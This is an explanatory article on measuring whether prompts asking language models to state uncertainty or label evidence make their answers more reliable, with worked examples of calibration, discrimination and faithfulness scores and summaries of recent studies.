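# Testing whether stated uncertainty and evidence labels make language model answers more reliable

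## What a disclosure prompt asks for, and four meanings of "reliable"

A large language model is a program that answers questions by producing text one small piece at a time. Its wrong answers tend to have the same grammar and assured tone as its right ones, so a reader who does not already know the subject has little basis for telling them apart. One simple remedy is a disclosure prompt, an instruction added to the question that tells the model to state its uncertainty, label the evidence for its claims, or both. It requires no retraining or access to the inside of the model, and chatbot users share such prompts as cures for invented facts.

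A model can write "I am fairly confident" before any answer, right or wrong, so finding out whether a disclosure prompt does more than change the tone takes an experiment. A researcher picks one model and a set of questions with reference answers. The model answers every question twice, once without the disclosure prompt (the baseline answer) and once with it (the prompted answer). A grader scores both sets. The difference in scores is the effect of the prompt, as long as nothing else differed between the two runs.

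A disclosure prompt can be a single sentence added to the question. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested four prompts of this kind. One reads "Convey your degree of confidence or uncertainty about your answer as a human would." Another tells the model to hedge precisely if it is uncertain. The baseline is the same question with nothing added.

### One answer in four forms

Take a trivia question: how old was the pianist Ken Noda when Ronald and Nancy Reagan invited him to perform at the White House? The reference answer is 20. A model could give that answer in any of these ways (the wordings are made up for illustration):

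| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Ken Noda was 20. |
| With a numerical confidence | Ken Noda was 20. Confidence: 70%. |
| With hedges | I'm not certain, but I think Ken Noda was 20. |
| With an evidence label | Ken Noda was 20 [from memory, no source checked]. |

The 70% is a stated confidence, the probability of being correct that the model gives in its answer. "I'm not certain" and "I think" are hedges, words or phrases that weaken a claim. The bracketed note is an evidence label, which shows what a claim rests on or how strong its support is.

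All four rows give the same age. The question comes from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which used a model to write 50 sentences in reply to the Noda question for human raters to assess. Ten were written at each of four levels of confidence, and ten decline to answer. The 40 that answer are all meant to give the same age but deliberately differ in how sure they sound. That depends on the level the prompt specified, not on what the model knows about Noda.

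Evidence labels give different information from confidence. A model may be almost certainly right that Paris is the capital of France without having a document at hand to support it, and a claim copied faithfully from a bad web page is well sourced but false. Some labelling schemes sort claims by where they came from. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) does this for AI agents, which are models that can operate tools such as an e-mail search. "Alice sent you 3 emails" counts as direct tool output if the search ran and returned that number. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference from what the e-mails contain. Claims that something is absent and claims with no tool evidence each have their own category. The paper argues that a plain split into verified and unverified would handle the claim about Alice's mood badly, because it may be a sound inference even though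 no tool output states it.

Other schemes grade how well a claim is supported. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses four grades: Verified, Supported, Plausible and Speculative. Software may lower a grade but never raise it, so that no conclusion has a higher grade than its weakest premise. Only output that a tool has actually returned can be graded Verified, and the model cannot assign that grade.

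A disclosure prompt alone supplies no such machinery. The model writes the label the same way it writes the rest of the answer, so the claim "verified" may itself be false. Even in an honest record, a named source may not support the statement, and a complete, unaltered record may accompany a false answer. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) makes both distinctions. Ozturk and Aydiner belong to the organisation that develops the system they describe, but the distinctions don't depend on that system.

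### What the comparison needs

Baseline answers already contain some hedges, because developers want their models to express doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, calls for phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" when the model has a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong. It also tells models to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. The test therefore measures what an extra instruction adds to the habits models learned in training, and a prompt that asks for a number departs further from those habits than one that asks for hedges.

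A confound is anything else that differs between the compared answers and could explain the difference in scores. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prints a direct prompt and a hedged prompt side by side. For questions from a reading-comprehension set, the direct prompt is the question plus a request for a one-sentence answer. For multiple-choice questions, the direct prompt asks for only the option letter, while the hedged prompt asks for a sentence that includes the letter. The paper uses these prompts to compare ways of estimating confidence, where this mismatch may not matter. In a test of the hedging instruction itself, the mismatch would be a confound, because a change in accuracy could come from the hedging or from letting the model write a full sentence.

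Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades answers. Liu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to split each answer into individual assertions, rate from 0 to 1 how decisively the text puts each one, check each against further answers to the same question, and decide whether the answer matches the reference. The instructions for the decisiveness rating include worked examples, such as a score of 0.689 for "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France". Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the models tested, so some of the answers it graded were its own.

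A simple right or wrong is too coarse for answers longer than a name or a date, so the grader uses a rubric, a written list of criteria that are each scored separately. A rubric for the Noda question might include whether the age is right, whether any added detail is false, and whether the label describes what the claim is actually based on. Ozturk and Aydiner argue that one overall mark for quality hides which property failed. Separate scores matter even more here because, if a criterion rewards any mention of uncertainty, the prompted Noda answer would earn a point just for obeying the prompt, even if the age were wrong.

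The remaining tool is token probability. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next, and the token probability of an answer is the probability assigned to its tokens. If a model asked for an age gives "20" a probability of 0.7, that figure exists whether or not the model states its confidence, so it can be used for baseline answers that contain no stated confidence. It may differ from a written "70%", because the written figure is itself text that the model generated. Token probability also depends on the wording of an answer, so "20" and "twenty" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. Outsiders can't always access these probabilities. Of the sixteen models that Liu and colleagues studied, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did not provide them.

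### Four things "more reliable" can mean

Most people who paste a disclosure prompt into a chatbot probably want fewer errors. In this sense, a prompt makes a model more reliable if it improves accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, regardless of their tone.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Of all the answers marked 70%, for example, about 70% should be right. Calibration can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Under one disclosure prompt, it writes 95% after every answer. Under a reworded prompt, it gives the same 100 answers but marks fifty of them 90% and the other fifty 30%. It gets 45 of the first fifty right and 15 of the second. The stated confidence now matches the results exactly, so a reader knows which fifty answers to check,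 but the model still gets 40 questions wrong.

Good calibration can also be nearly useless. The same model could write 60% after all 100 answers and match its record perfectly, but readers still wouldn't know which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

A third meaning is faithfulness, the agreement between how firmly a model words a claim and how consistently it makes that claim when asked repeatedly, whether or not the claim is true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, describe a model that is equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers to the same question. They argue that it should hedge whichever answer it gives, because another try could have produced the opposite. Hedging too much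 is unfaithful, as is hedging too little. The comparison applies to each claim separately. In "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", an example from Liu and colleagues, the hedge applies to the year and not to the profession. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models includes the similar aim of not conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than the model has.

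A faithful answer can still be wrong. If a model names the same wrong birthplace in all twenty tries and states it without hedging each time, it is perfectly faithful on that question, because its firm wording matches the consistency of its answers.

In the last sense, an answer is more reliable if it helps readers make better decisions, so that they act on it when it is right and check it or set it aside when it is wrong. OpenAI has a similar rule of thumb: a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, with more caution where a mistake would be serious. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, hedging improves wrong answers but makes right ones worse, so a prompt that adds hedges everywhere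 may help or harm depending on how many answers were wrong to begin with and how serious an error is.

Good disclosure can also fail if readers skip a well-calibrated "30%" or take an evidence label as proof that somebody checked. Scoring the text alone will not reveal this, so a researcher who cares about decisions has to observe how people use the answers.

### Two expectations about what the prompt does

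One expectation is that asking for disclosure makes the model check itself. This is plausible because a model's later text depends on its earlier text, so writing out what it knows and where the gaps are before it commits to an answer may steer it away from a bad guess. One of the longer prompts in *MetaFaith* takes this approach, asking the model to form an initial answer, look critically for gaps in the evidence, then revise. The model may also already have a weak internal signal of its own reliability that its wording fails to express, as Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They try to bring this signal out with further training. It is unclear whether an instruction could have some of the same effect.

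The rival expectation is that the prompt changes only the wording. Language models are good at imitating styles, and hedging is a style, as the Noda sentences illustrate. Another prompt in *MetaFaith* elicits hedges by giving the model "a shy and bashful personality" and asking for caution and humility. Self-checking may also come too late to help, since, as Guo and colleagues point out, a confidence score computed at the end of the reasoning arrives when the answer is already final. Some prompts rule out a change of substance. Liu and colleagues tried a two-stage prompt that has the model review its answer and rephrase it to convey its confidence while keeping the original content.

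The timing argument is incomplete, however, because the model receives the instruction before it writes anything, and many current models reason before giving the visible answer. Doubts raised in that reasoning can change the answer, even if the confidence figure comes last. The argument is strongest for a model that answers immediately and adds a confidence figure afterwards.

The two expectations predict different results. If the model checks itself, some answers should change, more often from wrong to right than the reverse, and hedges should appear mostly on the errors that remain. If only the wording changes, the answers should stay the same, apart from ordinary variation between runs, and hedges should be about as common on right answers as on wrong ones. An intermediate result is also possible, in which the answers stay the same but the hedges still appear mostly on the wrong ones.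 The prompt would then have corrected nothing, but a reader who notices the hedges could still make a better choice about which answers to check.

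## Scoring confidence stated as a number

A test of a disclosure prompt must measure whether the model expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than about its right ones. Stated confidence is the easiest kind of doubt to score because it is already a number, but a grader can also infer confidence from hedges and use the same formulas. The usual scores are calculated from the stated confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1, and whether the answer was right.

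### Four scores and two models

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. Model A writes 0.7 after every answer. Model B writes 0.95 after each right answer and 0.6 after each wrong one.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence lies from accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and takes the difference between the average confidence in each bin and the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average of these differences, with fuller bins counting for more:

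$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A perfect score is 0. All of A's answers fall in one bin, where the confidence is 0.7 and seven in ten are correct, so A's ECE is 0. B's answers fall in two bins. The seven at 0.95 are all correct, so accuracy and confidence differ by 0.05, and the three at 0.6 are all wrong, a difference of 0.6. B's ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.215.

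A therefore scores better on ECE, although its confidence doesn't indicate which of its answers are right. A reader could find all of B's errors by checking the answers marked 0.6.

ECE also depends on the bins. If one bin held both 0.6 and 0.95, B's ECE would drop to 0.145, because its slight underconfidence on right answers would offset part of its overconfidence on wrong ones. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers often report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. For B that is 0.845 − 0.7, or 0.145.

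The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Each of A's right answers costs 0.3² = 0.09 and each wrong one 0.7² = 0.49, which averages to 0.21. B's right answers cost 0.0025 and its wrong ones 0.36, for an average of about 0.11. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$ and the model states $c$, the expected cost is

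$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. The same identity holds for any group of answers with the same stated confidence, with $p$ as the group's accuracy. The left-hand part of the result is then the cost of miscalibration, and the rest is the cost of lumping right and wrong answers together. A's 0.21 consists entirely of lumping (0.7 × 0.3) and B's 0.11 entirely of miscalibration. A change in the Brier score alone therefore doesn't tell a researcher which of the two a prompt has improved.

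AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\left[\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\right]$$

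where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. B has 21 such pairs and gets the order right in all of them, so its AUROC is 1. All of A's pairs are ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Only the order counts. B would still score 1 if it wrote 0.02 after right answers and 0.01 after wrong ones.

A risk-coverage curve shows what happens when the model answers only if its confidence reaches some threshold $t$. Coverage is the share of questions it then answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

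$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}(c_i \ge t), \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(c_i \ge t)(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(c_i \ge t)}$$

With a threshold of 0.9, B answers seven questions and makes no errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 brings coverage to 100% and risk to 30%. A can only answer everything or nothing, and dropping some of its answers at random leaves the risk at 30% on average. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers over every $k$ from 1 to $n$. Evaluators decide separately how heavily to penalize a wrong answer compared with a declined question.

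| | ECE (lower is better) | Brier (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.215 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.065 |

B's fault is also much easier to repair. A researcher with some spare questions could learn that B's 0.95 means "right" and its 0.6 means "wrong", then relabel the numbers, but no relabelling would help A. AUROC is the more useful score for deciding which answers to check. Using the number as a probability in a decision requires calibration as well.

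Even a good AUROC doesn't prove that the confidence depends on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of evenly spread difficulty, with ten answers to each. One of their confidence estimators set confidence from the question's difficulty alone, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question received the same confidence. It still had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC was high because the estimator gave easy questions more confidence than hard ones. On equally hard questions, its AUROC would have been 0.5.

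### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

The mix of difficulty matters for real models too. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered study, in which researchers commit to their analyses in advance, of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The average stated confidence was 88% and the average accuracy 79%. That looks like moderate overconfidence, but the average combines large errors in opposite directions. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, illustrate this:

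| Question set | Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles | GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 0.50 |
| Law-school logic puzzles | o3 | 97% | 82% | 0.15 |
| School reading passages | GPT-4o | 93% | 79% | 0.15 |
| School reading passages | o3 | 98% | 76% | 0.22 |
| Science trivia | GPT-4o | 97% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Science trivia | o3 | 98% | 83% | 0.15 |

GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles, where it got about a third right, than on the reading passages, where it got nearly all right. Its ECE on the passages equals o3's on the puzzles, and both result from underconfidence. The puzzle figures come from only 86 questions because the researchers kept a question only if every model gave a usable answer. They also discarded 54 responses in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". That was reasonable for their purpose, but doing the same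 in a test of a disclosure prompt would remove some of the behaviour being studied.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability. As the margin widened from one year to 20, the models' average confidence rose less than the actual probability did. Confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, and the actual probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

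Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. Noise alone can produce it. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it varies less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The effect was much weaker in the reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. However, some of those models had probably memorised the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall pattern persisted among responses with no such signs.

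*Beyond Confidence* (2026) has similar results for twelve models. Average confidence minus accuracy ranged from −0.025 to 0.408 on its standard tasks and from 0.196 to 0.629 on its hard ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends partly on how hard the questions are, so ECEs from different question sets are hard to compare. A model that writes 80% after every answer has an ECE of 0.30 on a set where it gets half the answers right, 0 where it gets 80% right, and 0.15 where it gets 95% right. If one paper tests a prompt on hard questions and another tests a rival prompt on easy ones, the difference in ECE may therefore reflect the questions rather than the prompts.

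A disclosure prompt can also improve ECE merely by lowering every number. Taking ten points off each figure reduces ECE on a hard set, where the model starts out overconfident, but raises it on an easy one. AUROC stays the same in both cases because the order hasn't changed. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models claimed more confidence when told to act as an expert and less when told to act as a novice, with no notable change in performance. A prompt that makes the model timid could thus improve calibration on hard questions without making it any better at recognizing which answers are wrong. To detect this, a researcher should test the model with and without the prompt on the same mix of easy and hard questions, and report AUROC alongside ECE.

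### The same answers, measured in three contexts

Baseline answers contain no stated confidence, so researchers can use token probability instead. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much a comparison between stated confidence and token probability depends on the text that precedes the answer when researchers measure the probability.

Kim and Kang tested five openly available models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short-answer questions, giving 20 settings with between 734 and 1,155 questions each. The prompt asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then held the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on correctness fixed. They fed each answer back to the model that had produced it, placing it after three different pieces of text, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to the answer's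 tokens. They took the geometric mean of those probabilities to avoid penalising long answers.

| Text before the answer | ECE of token probability | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", with the answer opening the model's reply | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The question alone, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| The full request for a guess and a probability, with "Guess:" opening the reply | 0.308 | 0.757 |

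The bottom row is for the context in which the model originally wrote the answer. Stated confidence, which is the same in every row, had an average ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702.

For each setting, the researchers measured the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between the stated confidence and the token probability. With the bare question in the top row, the average size of the gap was 0.304. Switching to the original prompt changed the gap by 0.287 on average, so the choice of context mattered about as much as the difference being measured. In 8 of the 20 settings, the switch reversed which score had the lower ECE, and the 95% confidence intervals supported all eight reversals.

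The average ECE of the token probabilities is nearly the same in the top and bottom rows because large changes in individual settings cancel out. With the bare question, the token probability averaged 0.149 and was below the model's accuracy in 18 of 20 settings. With the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. The effect of this increase on calibration depended on how hard the questions were. The original prompt gave the better ECE in 8 of the 10 settings where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none of the settings where it got fewer than half right.

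Measured by AUROC, the token probabilities ranked the answers better under the original prompt than under the bare question in all 20 settings, which a change of scale alone could not have caused. On average, a researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence is the better guide to which answers are right, while one who used the original prompt would conclude that the token probabilities are.

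Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time and found that most of the improvement came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding the request for a probability lowered AUROC by 0.002 or 0.033, depending on the order of the edits. This is limited evidence against one form of the self-checking idea from the previous section, that asking for a probability makes the model examine its answer. The answers were fixed, so the experiment could not show whether the request leads a model to choose a different answer.

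A test of disclosure prompts should give the baseline the same instructions about length and format, and measure each answer's token probability under the prompt that produced it. When Kim and Kang compared the original prompt with one that asked for a short guess but no probability, the shift shrank to 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and the intervals supported no reversal.

The grading rule also affected the result. The default rule accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match instead lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39% on the three question sets where the stricter rule made sense. This moved the ECE gap by 0.181 under the bare question but by only 0.005 under the original prompt. Changing the formula used to estimate calibration error mattered far less, at most 0.027 on average. The shift between contexts was at least as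 large in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. The experiments did not cover closed models, long answers, or models that reason before answering, so the exact numbers may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

### Asking for confidence in different words

Getting a model to state its confidence doesn't require access to token probabilities, but the answer depends on the wording of the request. Xia and colleagues used seven prompts to ask nine models for their confidence. Some prompts changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100%, 0 to 10), some changed the key word ("probability", "certainty", "confidence"), and others offered set phrases such as "Almost certain", which the researchers converted to numbers. They defined robustness as 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence in an answer across prompts, averaged over all questions.

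Stated confidence was the least robust to rewording of the five methods compared. In one case, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer to a question about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. The comparison between methods is somewhat uneven, because the rewordings for stated confidence included changes of scale, while those for token probability were milder, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". But the spread for stated confidence is still a problem, because if seven reasonable wordings give seven different results, a researcher who reports one of them has partly measured the effect of the wording.

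High robustness does not make confidence trustworthy either. A Mistral model gave the wrong answer when asked who won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, and its confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 no matter how the researchers asked.

Xia and colleagues also checked whether confidence changes when the answer changes. Mistral's sampled answers to a question about the genre of *Amen*, a sitcom, included drama, rock and reggae, and its stated confidence in them was between 0.85 and 0.95. Across all the models, stated confidence distinguished answers with different meanings less well than random numbers did. However, the test rewards any difference, which gives random numbers an advantage.

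Kim and Kang found a similar weakness when they supplied the answer and had the model write only the probability. Confidence was only 0.056 higher on average for correct reference answers than for plausible wrong answers to the same question. It was higher for the wrong answer in 22% of pairs and equal in 46%. Confidence did drop for obvious mismatches, such as the answer to a different question, for which it averaged 0.183.

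In one of these tests, how an answer was written affected confidence more than whether it was correct. A trivia set listed several accepted forms of each answer, and models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, although both were correct. When Kim and Kang used that alternative as the right answer, plausible wrong answers received slightly more confidence than it did. Familiarity is one likely reason, since the main form matched the models' own correct answers far more often. Models also gave their own wrong answers somewhat more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions, even though the prompt didn't say who had written them.

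### A handful of round numbers

Models rarely use the whole scale. In LifeEval, 91% of the confidence figures from the non-reasoning models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from the reasoning models. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that each used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's answers. Gemini wrote 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

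Such clustering makes ECE fragile. Most bins are empty, so the score depends on accuracy at the two or three numbers the model states most often, and it can change with whether 90, 95 and 100 share a bin. Michael and colleagues gave exactly 1.0 its own bin to separate out answers stated with absolute certainty. Clustering also creates ties, and each tie between a right and a wrong answer pulls AUROC towards 0.5.

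Dai and Wang found that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the usual 0 to 100. The finding needs confirmation because some of their figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, so the answers it marked 100 were hardly more accurate than the rest. Since it marked two-thirds of its answers 100, its AUROC should be below 0.6, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. Averaging over three question sets is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

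Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) independently found the same clustering in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. When Qwen3-32B classified film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. With so few values, there are few thresholds for discarding the least certain answers. Discarding 23.6% of the answers left an accuracy of 97.9%, but reaching 98% required moving to the next threshold, which discarded 39.7%.

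Having few thresholds also makes it unclear how to draw a risk-coverage curve, or the related curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers discarded. Many researchers join the points with straight lines, which assumes intermediate thresholds that don't exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues argue for steps instead. The choice changed the ranking of the five methods they compared. One method samples four answers and uses how much they agree as its confidence, so its scores can take only a few values. Its area under the accuracy curve was 0.808 with straight lines, the best of the five, and 0.683 with steps, the worst. Token probabilities, which rarely tie, scored 0.723 either way.

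Where token probabilities are available, they can be used to calculate a finer-grained confidence score with little extra computation. A model that writes "95" might have given the digit 9 a probability of 0.7 and the digit 8 a probability of 0.3 in the tens place, then 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2 in the units place. Weighting each digit by its probability gives 63 + 24 + 4 = 91. With this method, Merdjanovska and colleagues obtained at least 630 distinct values on each of their four datasets. On the film reviews, they reached 98% accuracy after discarding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. The method treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.

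### Correctness or commitment

All of these scores treat stated confidence as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) questions that assumption with a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, a model answers a question and then, in a separate step, rates its confidence, without having been told what the second stage involves. In the second, it is shown its own answer and chooses whether to give it to a fictitious user or abstain with "I don't know."

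Kumaran could then ask how well the same confidence rating predicted two outcomes, whether the answer was right and whether the model later stood by it. He calculated an AUROC for each and subtracted:

$$\text{decision–truth gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means that confidence predicts the model's decision better than it predicts the truth. Kumaran tested four non-reasoning models on two question sets, using a numerical scale and a scale of ten labelled levels. Numerical confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.68. Token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. The gap for confidence on the labelled scale was positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, from 0.05 to 0.26, and the numerical scale gave similar results in most of them. The gap for token probabilities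 was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight.

Kumaran takes seriously the possibility that a positive gap can arise even when stated confidence reflects what the model believes. Suppose the model forms a rough estimate of whether it is right, reports that estimate as its confidence, and abstains whenever it falls below some cut-off. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes abstention in much this way. The estimate would then predict abstention almost perfectly, because it determines abstention, but its ability to predict correctness would be limited by the model's knowledge of the subject. The gap alone therefore can't show that confidence measures anything other than the model's belief about whether it is right.

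Kumaran therefore removed the part of the labelled-scale confidence ratings that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (median 0.49). He concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to stand by the answer.

That conclusion goes slightly further than the test allows. If one rough estimate determines both the report and the decision, an error in the estimate will shift both the same way. The error will therefore still predict abstention after controlling for token probabilities, without predicting correctness. Kumaran expects the remainder to predict neither outcome on this account, but that would be true only if the error affected the report but not the decision. So the experiment gives good evidence that part of stated confidence predicts the model's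 later decision and is unrelated to correctness. It doesn't settle whether that part is a readiness to commit or an error in the model's judgement of itself. In either case, keeping confident answers and withdrawing doubtful ones shows only that a model is consistent, and a researcher still needs reference answers to find out whether the confidence is justified.

Measurements inside one of the models support the same conclusion. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Google's Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before it was offered the option to abstain. The classifiers predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.66. Changing that activity along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

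The gap was also positive in 15 of 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four question sets, with a median of 0.16. But the case for relying on token probabilities is weaker for these models. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two measures, stated confidence was better than token probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A reasoning model may settle most of its uncertainty in the text it writes before the answer, so the answer's token probability can be high whether or not the reasoning was sound.

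## Scoring uncertainty stated in words

A hedge such as "I think" has no number attached, so researchers must assign one before scoring it. Yona and colleagues use a judge model to do this when measuring faithfulness, and Liu and colleagues use a revised version of that method in *MetaFaith*.

### From one answer to a faithfulness score

A hedge usually applies to one claim rather than the whole answer, so the judge first splits the answer into assertions. Suppose a model answers the Noda question with "Ken Noda is a pianist, and he was almost certainly 20." (The wording and the numbers that follow are made up.) The answer contains two assertions, one about his profession and one about his age.

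The judge then gives each assertion a decisiveness score from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to the assertion based only on the answer's wording. A flat statement scores about 1, and one hedged with "almost certainly" might score 0.9.

Next, the researcher puts the same question to the model again, usually 20 times, and the judge checks each new answer against each assertion. Liu and colleagues count an answer as 1 if it supports the assertion, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the judge gives no clear verdict. The average is the model's consistency, which serves as its confidence in the assertion. If 19 of the 20 new answers support "pianist" and 8 support "20", the confidence scores are 0.95 and 0.4.

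Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence over the $N$ assertions $A_1, \dots, A_N$:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

| Assertion | Decisiveness | Consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noda is a pianist | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| He was 20 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The average gap is 0.275, so F is 0.725. If the model had written "he may have been 20" and the judge had scored that at 0.5, the second gap would shrink to 0.1 and F would rise to 0.925, even though the age would be the same and no more likely to be right.

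Padding an answer also raises its score. Suppose the original answer also mentioned that Reagan was a president and that the White House is in Washington, both stated flatly and with perfect consistency. F would rise from 0.725 to about 0.86, even though the answer would be just as overconfident about the age. A disclosure prompt that makes answers longer could raise F in this way, so a researcher should report the number of assertions per answer, or score only the assertion that answers the question.

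The confidence score also depends on how the judge counts agreement. Yona and colleagues count how many new answers contradict the assertion, not how many support it. When asked where Barack Obama was born, a model might say "Honolulu, Hawaii" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half. These answers don't contradict each other, so the method scores the model's confidence in Honolulu as 1. A strict test of support would put it nearer 0.5, because "Hawaii" doesn't establish the city. The original method assumes one assertion per answer, but the later version can handle several.

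Two choices in *MetaFaith* make its consistency figures harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues obtained the extra answers by beam search, which looks for the most probable answers instead of drawing them at random. These answers can be near copies of one another, so their agreement may overstate how consistent the model is. The researchers also tried other measures of confidence but set them aside because they matched decisiveness poorly. Choosing a measure partly because it matches decisiveness biases the results towards finding faithfulness.

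### Averaging over many answers

The plain average of F over a set of questions depends heavily on how consistent the model is. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1 and F equals its consistency, so the model could average 0.9 on easy questions without expressing any uncertainty.

To correct for this, Yona and colleagues introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by consistency, average F within each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. In symbols,

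$$\text{cMFG} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim U[0,1]}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[F \mid \text{conf} = v]\,\big]$$

where $v$ takes every level of confidence from 0 to 1 equally often. A model that never hedges now scores 0.5, which the paper treats as the baseline for wording that ignores consistency.

That baseline is too low. If a model words every answer with the same decisiveness $d$, its cMFG is

$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

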